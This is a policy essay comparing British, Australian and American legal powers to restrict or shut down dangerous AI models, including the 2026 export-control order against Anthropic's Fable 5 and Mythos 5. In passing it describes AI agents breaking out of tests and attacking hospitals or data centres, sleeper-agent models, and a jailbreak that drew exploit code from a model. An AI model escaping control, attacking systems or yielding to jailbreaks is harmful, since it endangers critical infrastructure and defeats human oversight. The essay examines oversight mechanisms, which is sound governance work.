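Suppose thousands of businesses use a model that its developer hosts. A researcher warns the regulator that a certain prompt makes the model write working attacks on hospital software. The developer needs a week to check the warning and fix the flaw. If the warning is right, attackers will do $2 billion of damage in that week.

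A shutdown would prevent all of the damage and cost customers $50 million. Restricting access by blocking attack code and admitting only verified users would prevent $1,600 million of the damage and cost customers $5 million. Customers would bear these costs even if the warning were wrong.

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real. The expected net benefit, in millions of dollars, is 1,600*p* − 5 for the restriction, 2,000*p* − 50 for the shutdown and zero for doing nothing. Comparing them in pairs gives three thresholds:

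- The restriction beats doing nothing if 1,600*p* > 5, so *p* must be above 5/1,600, or 0.31%.
- The shutdown beats doing nothing if 2,000*p* > 50, so *p* must be above 50/2,000, or 2.5%.
- The shutdown beats the restriction if 2,000*p* − 50 > 1,600*p* − 5. This simplifies to 400*p* > 45, so *p* must be above 11.25%.

The last threshold is high because the shutdown costs $45 million more than the restriction but prevents only $400 million more in losses. The table shows the results for four probabilities.

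| Chance that the threat is real | Net benefit of restriction | Net benefit of shutdown | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −$1.8m | −$46m | Do nothing |
| 1% | $11m | −$30m | Restrict |
| 5% | $75m | $50m | Restrict |
| 20% | $315m | $350m | Shut down |

An official whose only power is to shut the model down should do nothing at 1% and accept an expected loss of $20 million. At 5%, the official should shut the model down, although a restriction would be worth $25 million more. Graded powers help most at 2.5%, where doing nothing and shutting down are equally good and a restriction is worth $35 million more than either.

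An official can restrict access on Monday and shut the model down on Wednesday if the evidence gets stronger. This option, which the calculation leaves out, makes restriction an even better first step unless most of the damage would come before Wednesday.

Larger possible harms lower all the thresholds. If the damage were $200 billion and the restriction still prevented 80% of it, a shutdown would be better than the restriction at probabilities above 0.11%, instead of 11.25%. If the harm had no upper limit, any probability above zero would justify a shutdown whatever it cost, even if the only evidence were a claim from an unreliable source. The formula would then be no help in deciding. A legislature would need a separate rule for catastrophes that sets the minimum evidence an official needs before acting on a threat. Maldonado's exception for a "credible" catastrophic risk is a rule of this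 kind, but someone would still have to define "credible".

The case for a shutdown is also stronger if attackers can get round the restriction. If the restriction prevents only half of the damage, a shutdown becomes the better choice when the probability of the threat is above 4.5%. If it prevents only a tenth, all three thresholds meet at 2.5%. A restriction that prevents less than that is never the best choice, because it costs a tenth as much as a shutdown. An official who puts the probability at 8% and trusts the original estimate of the restriction's effectiveness would restrict access, even though a shutdown would be the better choice. The regulator should therefore have someone try to break a restriction on the day it takes effect.

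## Ministerial shutdown powers in Britain and Australia

If attackers get round a restriction, or an agent is already spreading between computers, somebody needs the authority to shut the system down. In Britain and Australia that would probably be a minister. Neither country has a law written specifically for shutting down an AI model. Members of Britain's Parliament spent much of 2026 arguing over whether to write one, while Australia has a general law on critical infrastructure that could partly serve this purpose.

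A law that lets a minister give such an order has to settle:

- who decides, and whether anybody else has to agree
- the trigger
- the target, which could be a developer, a data centre or a customer
- whom the minister must consult, and when the minister can skip it
- what notice the company gets, and how long the order lasts
- what happens to a company that disobeys
- how the company can challenge the order, and what parliament learns about it

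Drafters of emergency powers often define the trigger carefully but rush the other provisions, and the main British proposal has this fault.

### What British ministers can already do

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in 2025 that the government lacked the emergency powers to respond to a disaster involving AI. It recommended powers to demand information from companies and to restrict access to models.

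Britain has one very broad emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets ministers make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Ministers can use these regulations to prohibit activities and even to order the destruction of property, so they could probably order a data centre to be switched off. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

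Ministers can use the Act only if existing laws would be too slow or too weak. Officials would then have to draft the regulations while the attack continued, and data centre staff would not have practised following them. The government didn't use the Act even during the Covid pandemic. The think tank's conclusion is therefore slightly too strong legally but about right in practice.

### The shutdown amendment in the Commons

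The most detailed British text is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the Bill that would introduce two-stage incident reports. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) would allow the Secretary of State, a senior minister, to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the amendment, and eleven other MPs signed it, including two Conservatives. The campaign group ControlAI worked with Sobel on the proposal, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

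The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network.
- An AI system that a data centre uses or deploys has caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting autonomously.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk. This means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, defence or intelligence, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

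This trigger covers both actual and threatened harm, and both misuse and loss of control. But unlike California's definition of a catastrophic risk, it contains no numbers, so the minister would decide what "large-scale" means and might include a power cut in one city.

The trigger also has a gap that the sponsors probably did not intend. The amendment defines a system as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in Britain, or providers of essential services, have access to it. Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model in a British data centre, and its agents break out and attack hospitals. The minister could not order a shutdown, however severe the harm, because hardly anyone outside the company has access to the model. An unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in. The minister would have a case only if a public model, such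 as GPT-5.6 Sol, had also contributed.

Sobel calls these "last-resort powers", but the minister would not have to try a lesser measure first or show that none would work. The amendment also offers no lesser measure, so an official who wanted to cut one group of agents off from the internet would have to find the authority elsewhere.

#### Preparation and restart

The preparation rules are the best part of the amendment. Regulations would have to make data-centre operators install the equipment they need to carry out a shutdown, set up secure channels to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Secure channels matter because an attacker who can forge a shutdown order can close a data centre without hacking it. Exercises would let operators find out before an attack whether they can switch off one customer's machines or only the whole building.

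Before a data centre could resume operations, it would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent a repeat. The amendment leaves the details of this review to the regulations. It doesn't specify who would judge whether the measures are good enough, and it sets no deadline for a decision. The shutdown order has no time limit either, so a data centre could stay closed for months while its customers, most of whom had nothing to do with the incident, looked for computing capacity elsewhere.

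#### The company's rights

The minister would have no duty to consult anyone before giving an order, not even the operator who would have to carry it out. The amendment gives companies some protection afterwards, but ties it to the wrong event.

An operator would commit an offence by breaking the preparation and restart rules. If the minister reasonably believed that somebody had committed this offence or might be about to, the government could itself close premises, turn off systems or take any other action necessary to control the risk. The minister would then have to give the operator written reasons and explain the operator's right to go to the High Court, which could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and order compensation.

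These rights apply only when the government steps in itself. An operator that obeyed the original order at once could still seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether an order was lawful rather than whether it was right, but the amendment would give it no right to written reasons or to ask for compensation. The amendment therefore gives more rights to an operator that resists than to one that cooperates. It also does not expressly make disobeying the shutdown order an offence, although the regulations could add that. Both faults would be easy to correct, the first by giving every recipient of an order the same notice and the same access to the court.

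Within seven days of giving an order, the minister would have to lay a report before Parliament giving the reasons for the order, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The order would stay in force even if both Houses criticised it. The Civil Contingencies Act is stricter, because regulations made under it lapse unless Parliament approves them.

The minister would also have to report every six months on what might cause such emergencies, including AI systems that could escape human oversight. ControlAI says this could be the first legal definition of superintelligence, but it would have little effect because it only determines what the six-monthly report must cover. A minister would not have to show that a system was superintelligent before shutting it down.

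The amendment provides that regulations "may" give the minister a shutdown power. Even if Parliament had adopted it, the amendment alone would not have created that power, because a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to make the regulations.

### The Lords version and the government's refusal

The Bill left the House of Commons without the amendment after the debate of 16 June 2026. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September. He also wanted the government to be able to shut down data centres when national security was under threat.

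The UK government rejected the idea of a kill switch, arguing that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the same model remained available or was developed elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026, citing the BBC).

This is a good argument about misuse, because a criminal who loses access to a model in Britain can reach it through a server in another country within minutes. It is much weaker when the dangerous system is running on British machines, because switching them off ends its attack even if others have copies of the model. A shutdown also gains time if those copies have not attacked anyone.

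Some of the sponsors' replies answer the objection better than others. Sobel told *The Telegraph* that superintelligent AI outside human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, but that does not show that a British switch would work. Sobel has also argued that Britain is not sovereign without one, but a power over British data centres gives Britain no control over a model in Virginia. Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" for halting a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. This is a better reply because a local shutdown could help in that case, provided the system is running in Britain.

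A shutdown power does nothing about Britain's reliance on foreign technology, as ITPro noted in a headline, and switching off a foreign model could leave a hospital or a bank with no replacement. On 16 June the Commons had rejected, by 255 votes to 77, a clause that would have required a strategy for this dependence, according to UK Parliament.

The government's position was not entirely consistent. On 4 September Howse reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems posing serious national security risks. Such a restriction would face the same objection about models available abroad. On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that when agents act beyond their instructions, the government must be able to establish quickly what went wrong and "contain the risks". Narayan announced plans for responding to such incidents, but no power to order a shutdown.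 Later that month the government added a clause on AI agents, which mainly concerns evidence, notification, inspections and tests.

### National security directions in Part 4 of the Bill

The case for a separate shutdown clause may be weaker than it appears, because Part 4 of the same Bill would give ministers a similar power. A minister could give a regulated organisation a binding direction when a compromise of its computer systems, or the threat of one, puts national security at risk. Narayan, who called the power a backstop, told the Commons committee on the Bill in February that the government could require "any action that is necessary and proportionate for national security", according to UK Parliament.

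Regulated organisations would include large data centres. Under the Bill, unauthorised access to a system or interference with it counts as a compromise. If agents seized administrator rights in a British data centre and threatened national security, a minister could probably direct the operator to switch off the affected machines. This would apply whether the model was public or experimental, so Part 4 avoids the gap in Sobel's amendment. It also lets a minister start with a milder step, such as disconnecting a single server. But it would not require anyone to install a secure channel or rehearse a shutdown in advance.

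Small data centres might not be covered, because the Bill sets size thresholds in megawatts. Baroness Kidron proposed in August that Ofcom should be able to include a smaller site if an incident there would have a significant impact on the economy or society, according to UK Parliament. A government amendment for the Lords committee stage is broader. It would let ministers extend the directions to any organisation that carries out an activity they consider essential to the economy or daily life, or that supplies essential goods or services to such an organisation.

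#### Orders to stop using a supplier's product

The government also proposed a new kind of order, the vendor-related direction, set out in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026). A minister could give one to an essential organisation if its use of goods or services from another company, based anywhere in the world, might endanger national security. The direction could ban the organisation from using a product, or require it to remove, disable or modify one.

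Suppose a British water company uses an American developer's model to manage its pumps, and intelligence officials learn that the model contains a hidden flaw. A minister could order the water company to disable the model, but the order would bind only the water company, so the developer could keep running the model for everyone else. To protect the whole country this way, the minister would have to identify every essential organisation that uses the model and order each one to disable it.

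The government also wants the option of a mandatory referral scheme. Organisations would have to refer certain purchases to the minister, who would decide whether to give a direction. If the scheme covered AI contracts, the government would already have a list of which organisations use which AI systems when an emergency began.

#### Consultation, secrecy and the exceptions

Before giving a vendor-related direction, the minister would have to consult the organisation, the vendor and anyone else the minister thought appropriate. This duty would apply only "so far as it is reasonably practicable", which would excuse a minister who has only an hour to act. It also would not apply to the extent that consultation would be contrary to the interests of national security. Since all these directions concern national security, a minister who would rather not consult will often have an argument against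 it.

The direction would have to name the product, give reasons, state when it takes effect and set a reasonable period for each required action. The minister could leave out the reasons on national security grounds. If secrecy was necessary and proportionate, the minister could also forbid the recipient to reveal that the direction exists, and forbid those consulted to reveal that the consultation took place. A water company bound to secrecy in this way could not warn another that uses the same model.

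Clement-Jones proposed a much longer consultation for directions that apply to a whole category of organisations. It would be public, last at least eight weeks unless urgency justified less, and end with a published response before the direction took effect. A direction to one named organisation on national security grounds would be exempt. But an emergency direction to every hospital would still need some public consultation and a published response, and an attacker could read both. The rule is odd coming from a peer who also proposed an emergency shutdown power, and it would need a full exemption for emergencies.

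Parliament would normally have to approve in advance the regulations naming the organisations or categories covered by vendor-related directions. In urgent cases, a minister could make these regulations first. They would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them, but anything already done under them would remain valid. The 28 days exclude any period when either House is adjourned for more than four days, so regulations made just before a six-week summer recess could last ten weeks without a vote.

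#### What Parliament and the courts would see

On 10 February Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesperson, asked whether Parliament would have some way to scrutinise directions that ministers had redacted. Narayan said yes. Nine days later Narayan wrote to the committee that ministers would lay copies before Parliament by default, and that where national security prevented this, alternatives "could be used", such as private reading rooms and briefings for individual opposition spokespeople. Spencer objected that "could" is not the same as "will". His objection is sound, because the directions that ministers keep secret are the ones that most need outside scrutiny.

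Vendor-related directions would receive even less scrutiny. The minister would publish a notice with a summary, but could omit anything that might harm national security or do unreasonable commercial harm. An annual report would give the number of directions and the kinds of service affected, but not the reasons for the directions. A member of Parliament might learn that ministers gave three directions in the energy sector without being able to tell whether any was justified.

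A company that broke a direction could face a financial penalty. Clement-Jones, following a recommendation by the Lords Constitution Committee, proposed a right of appeal to the Upper Tribunal within 28 days. The tribunal would look at the facts afresh instead of asking only whether the minister had acted lawfully. It could hear secret evidence in the company's absence, with a specially appointed representative protecting the company's interests. But a company could appeal only against the finding that it had disobeyed or against the penalty, so a company that obeyed a mistaken order would have no right of appeal. It could still seek judicial review, though judges usually defer to ministers on national security.

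As of 5 December the Bill was still not law.

### Australia's three steps

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 has the graded structure that Sobel's amendment lacks. It covers 11 sectors, including energy, water, health care and data storage. Since December 2021, Part 3A of the Act has let the government respond to a serious incident in three steps.

The Minister for Home Affairs authorises each step at the request of the department's top official, the secretary. The minister must be satisfied that an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and that it affects or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset. There must also be a material risk of serious damage to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security. The minister can authorise a step only if no other regulatory system offers a practical and effective response.

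Each step then has further conditions:

1. Information directions. The secretary can order a company to hand over information that may help the government decide whether to use its other powers. The order must be proportionate and technically feasible.
2. Action directions. The secretary can order a company to do something, or to stop doing it. The minister can authorise this only if the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself. The order must also be reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible.
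3. Direct intervention. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, can enter the company's systems and act for itself, for example by deleting a program or disconnecting a computer. The minister must be satisfied that an action direction would not be a practical and effective response, and the prime minister and the defence minister must both agree.

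The last-resort condition is therefore part of the legal test. But if a company plainly cannot contain an attack, the minister can skip the earlier steps, intervene directly and explain why an order would have been useless. A 2024 amendment extended the first two steps to incidents other than cyberattacks, such as floods, but direct intervention is still limited to cyber incidents.

The Australian government must consult the company at every step, unless the delay would frustrate the effectiveness of the measure. This exception is narrower than Britain's, under which a minister could cite national security, a reason courts can hardly check. An Australian official has to show that consulting would have taken too long, and a court can check the timing afterwards.

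An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, after which the minister has to make a new one. This forces someone to review the facts, and nothing in the British texts forces a similar review of a shutdown order. A person who disobeys an action direction can go to prison for up to two years.

Courts and parliament have less say over Part 3A decisions than the careful tests might suggest. The Australian parliament excluded these decisions from its main statute on judicial review. Companies can still challenge them under the constitution, but judges can only strike down an unlawful decision, not replace it with a better one. The secretary reports to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security, which does much of its work in private. Sobel's amendment is more open because it provides for a seven-day report and public debate.

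#### An example

Suppose AI agents running in an American data centre break into an Australian electricity company. The government could use an information direction to learn which accounts and servers the agents had reached. If the company refused to disconnect its control systems, the government could force it to with an action direction. If the company had lost control of those systems, the Signals Directorate could disconnect them.

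Australia would have protected one company, but the agents in America would still be running and could move on to the next.

If the same agents were running in an Australian data centre, the government could probably direct the operator to switch off the machines. The Act allows directions about assets in the covered sectors other than the one that was hit. Such a direction would be very close to the shutdown order in Sobel's amendment. The operator would normally have a hearing first.

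### Section 32 and the 2026 reform

The powers in Part 3A apply only when an incident is under way or imminent. For slower threats, section 32 of the Act lets the minister order the operator of a critical infrastructure asset to do or stop doing something when there is a risk of an act or omission that would be prejudicial to security.

The minister can use this power only if the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation, the domestic intelligence agency, has issued a formal adverse security assessment of the company, the government has tried to negotiate in good faith, and no other regulatory system is available to deal with the risk. The minister must also consult the state or territory government concerned and invite the company to respond, normally within 28 days but sooner if the matter is urgent.

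In 2026 the Australian government consulted on draft amendments that would loosen these conditions. *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), a response dated 30 April from the charity Good Ancestors, describes two changes to section 32. The minister would only have to "obtain and consider" advice instead of waiting for a formal adverse assessment. The draft would also soften the requirement that no other regulatory system be available.

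Good Ancestors supports both changes because a compromised model in several sectors could do cascading harm "within hours". Part 3A already allows a fast response once an incident is imminent, so this reason is weaker than it seems. The changes matter more for a model that has not yet done anything. The charity gives the example of a sleeper agent, a model whose training has left it with hidden behaviour that appears only under specific conditions. If officials found evidence of one in the electricity grid, they might be unable to show that an incident was imminent, and 28 days of correspondence would be a long delay.

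The reform could also remove a safeguard for companies. A company can challenge an adverse security assessment before a tribunal, which can examine the evidence. If the minister no longer needs an assessment, the company may have nothing to challenge there. The amendments ought to provide an equivalent review of the advice that replaces the assessment.

Another proposed change would let the minister restrict high-risk vendors, products or services across a whole class of assets or an entire sector, after determining that the product "poses a material risk that is prejudicial to national security". Like Britain's vendor-related direction, this power would apply to the vendor's customers. But a single Australian order could cover every electricity company, which would be useful when many of them use the same AI model.

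Good Ancestors argues that the minister could not use this power well without knowing more about the models. It wants developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results, and the government to set up an incident reporting system, which could begin as a voluntary scheme in an existing agency. In its survey of AI threats, 78–93% of the experts, depending on the threat, rated the government's current measures as inadequate. The charity ran the survey itself, with input from 64 experts, so the figures are suggestive at best. Its practical argument is stronger, because a minister cannot show that a model poses a material risk if nobody in the government has seen any tests of it.

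The charity also argues that a model without a detailed system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and test results, is almost certainly an unacceptable risk for critical infrastructure. That is a sensible rule for a power company choosing a supplier, but it would be too crude as the basis for a national ban, because a missing card could mean a dangerous model or just a small developer.

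### Can these powers reach an AI developer?

AI development is not one of the 11 sectors covered by the Australian Act. A developer comes under the Act only through another role, such as running a data centre in Australia that serves the government, or perhaps managing part of a power company's systems under contract. The Act does not treat assets outside Australia as critical infrastructure. OpenAI's agents breached a Medicare statistics portal in 2026, but Australia could not have used the Act to order OpenAI to stop a test on computers in America.

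The British texts have almost the same limit. Sobel's amendment covers data centres in Britain and the systems in them, and the Part 4 directions bind essential organisations and their suppliers. Ministers could name a developer as a supplier of essential services, and the government's amendments allow a direction to require action outside Britain, but an American company might not obey.

In both countries, a minister has the most power over a dangerous model when it runs on local machines, less when it runs abroad but local companies use it, and very little when it attacks from abroad and has no local customers. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face would have fallen into the last group for either government. The table compares the main texts.

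| | Britain: Sobel's amendment | Britain: vendor-related directions | Australia: section 32 | Australia: Part 3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Not adopted | Government amendment to a Bill | In force; reform draft published in 2026 | In force |
| Who decides | Secretary of State | Secretary of State or Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster | Home affairs minister | Home affairs minister; prime minister and defence minister must agree to intervention |
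| Trigger | Network compromise involving AI that poses a catastrophic risk | Possible national security risk from a supplier's product | Risk of an act or omission prejudicial to security | Serious incident, actual or imminent, affecting critical infrastructure |
| Target | Data centre, or AI system in one | Organisation that uses the product | Operator of a critical asset | Company responsible for or running an asset in a covered sector |
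| Consultation | None | Organisation, vendor and others | Company and state or territory government | Company |
| When the minister can skip or shorten it | Not applicable | If impracticable or contrary to national security | Shorter period if urgent | If delay would frustrate the measure |
| Lesser measures first? | No | No, but the order must be necessary and proportionate | Yes: negotiation and other regulation | Yes, for intervention |
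| Written reasons | Only if the government steps in itself | Yes, unless national security prevents it | Company sees the proposed order in advance | Not comparable: company learns of the order through consultation |
| Time limit | None; review before restart | None | None | 20 days, renewable |
| Disobedience | Offence for breaking preparation and restart rules | Financial penalty | Civil penalty | Up to two years in prison for disobeying an action direction |
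| Challenge | High Court if the government steps in; otherwise judicial review | Judicial review; tribunal appeal proposed | Tribunal review of the security assessment; courts | Constitutional review only |
| Parliament | Report within seven days, then a debate | Annual figures | Annual report | Report to the intelligence committee |

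## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

The United States has no law written for shutting down an AI model, but in June 2026 its Commerce Department caused a worldwide shutdown of two of the most capable models through export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone.

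### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order that relied on cooperation, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

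Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the action against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the order. The action contradicted the spirit of the order more than its wording, because the clause denies only that this order creates a licensing power, and section 5 preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so Anthropic could not have sued the government for breaking it.

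### From release to return

Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic receives Commerce's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and withdraws both models |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress send Commerce twelve questions |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government |
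| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before any export or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore also barred unlicensed transfers to many people living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff.

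The order was formally a licence requirement, not a ban. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no licence and no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick gave no reasons. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that it believed the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of one.

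The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a warning. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or pull the model and that the company had refused. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents computers to it, had found the jailbreak. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to the Treasury secretary. If that is right, any warning came about a day before the order.

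Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", and he lifted Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on both models ended on 30 June.

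By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to stop the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. It calls these promises commitments, not conditions. But just before Lutnick eased the order, he mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", so promises of this kind were probably part of what the government required.

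### The dispute over the jailbreak

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government's best argument is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and provided Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anyone who fully removed Fable 5's safeguards would have had roughly the same abilities as Mythos 5's users.

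Anthropic replies that nobody came close to doing that. It tested the reported technique on other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. In its first statement, Anthropic described only the discovery of minor, already known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, though every other model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Sacks's description therefore had some basis but looks exaggerated. But Anthropic compared only what the technique produced in Amazon's report, and a determined attacker might have got more out of it.

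Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from that office tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That view is hard to reconcile with an emergency, unless the researchers reached it only after the order.

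Critics suspect a motive other than security, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration issued the order to hurt a company it disliked. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*, however, accepts that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern, even if it was disproportionate.

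The courts have not settled why Commerce acted in June, as both rulings concern the Pentagon. In August, a judge in California called the Pentagon's supply chain risk label "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September, a divided appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Anthropic's models, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

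Commerce did not publish an evaluation with its order, though one would answer most of these questions. Even the 12 June letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House.

### How export law reached an AI service

The order depended on a chain of four steps:

1. BIS can privately inform a company that a particular export now needs a licence. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
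2. A release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.
3. Commerce treated access to a model on Anthropic's servers as a release of technology.
4. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so a rule about exports ended domestic use as well.

It is doubtful that using a model amounts to receiving its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user types a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. BIS has said that potential access alone to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could respond that foreign competitors copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. But the deemed-export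 rule exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though skilled people can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein considers whether an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. That theory is more promising, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves rather than any kind of answer. The weights are the easiest thing to control as technology, so an order limited to them would have been easier to defend. But it would not have taken Fable 5 offline, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use the model.

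The order's worldwide scope is also hard to justify. One of the rules Lutnick cited covers military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order applied equally to a Canadian programmer. He also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented, since earlier letters usually concerned sales to specific buyers.

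In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing law already covered such use.

### What Anthropic could do about it

Anthropic had no right to a hearing before the order took effect. It could apply for licences, which is practical for a shipment of chips but not for a service with millions of users. It could also appeal to the head of BIS, but he reported to Lutnick, who had signed the letter. The export statute rules out the usual kind of lawsuit against a federal agency's decision, which leaves mainly claims that an official exceeded their legal authority or violated the Constitution.

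Other departments provided no check either. Kessler told the House committee that licence decisions need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments but an "is informed" letter does not. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans had asked whether Commerce had followed the process of public notice and consultation between departments that the statute requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control. Kessler's answer does not settle that question. The four also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, which an order should state.

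### The effect on customers

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", though it had been on sale for only three days. Many of those people could use an older Claude model instead, so the number of users is a poor measure of the damage.

The best-documented case is that of Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian developers, which told a federal court that losing the models was making its business less viable. Legion argues that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest". It also relies on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. In February the Supreme Court used that doctrine to strike down the administration's emergency tariffs. But the government lifted the controls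 a week after Legion sued, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

Users of Mythos 5 lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software before attackers did, even though the reported jailbreak concerned only Fable 5. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that the order hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Anthropic's foreign staff could not use Mythos 5 until 26 June or Fable 5 until 30 June. Rozenshtein had warned that such a ban might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

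### The order compared with a purpose-made one

Rasser proposes a law that would give an independent agency 72 hours to check a claim about an urgent threat. The agency could then impose a temporary order, and would have to publish a written decision within 30 days. The second column below combines this proposal with the safeguards in the British and Australian texts.

| Part | A purpose-made order | The order of 12 June |
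|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A defined danger, which someone independent has confirmed | Possible foreign military use; no published evidence |
| Target | The dangerous function, group of users or model | Every foreign user; in practice, everyone |
| Notice | Written reasons, even if the order is immediate | Immediate, without reasons |
| Duration | A fixed limit, after which the order lapses | "Until further notice" |
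| Review | A prompt hearing and a court that can examine the facts | Appeal within Commerce; narrow claims in court |

The June order fails on every row of the table, but it was faster than Rasser's scheme would have been. If the 72-hour check had begun when Anthropic received the letter, a temporary order might not have come until 15 June. An attacker with a serious jailbreak could do a lot of harm over that weekend. A better rule would let the government act first and require the check within 72 hours.

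Under Rasser's deadlines, the written decision would have been due in mid-July, about two weeks after the actual controls ended. Fable 5 might therefore have stayed offline longer, although confirmation that the jailbreak was narrow should have ended the order early. For a narrow jailbreak, Rasser recommends a patch and monitoring, one of the lesser measures that would have spared most customers. The dispute ended in a similar way.

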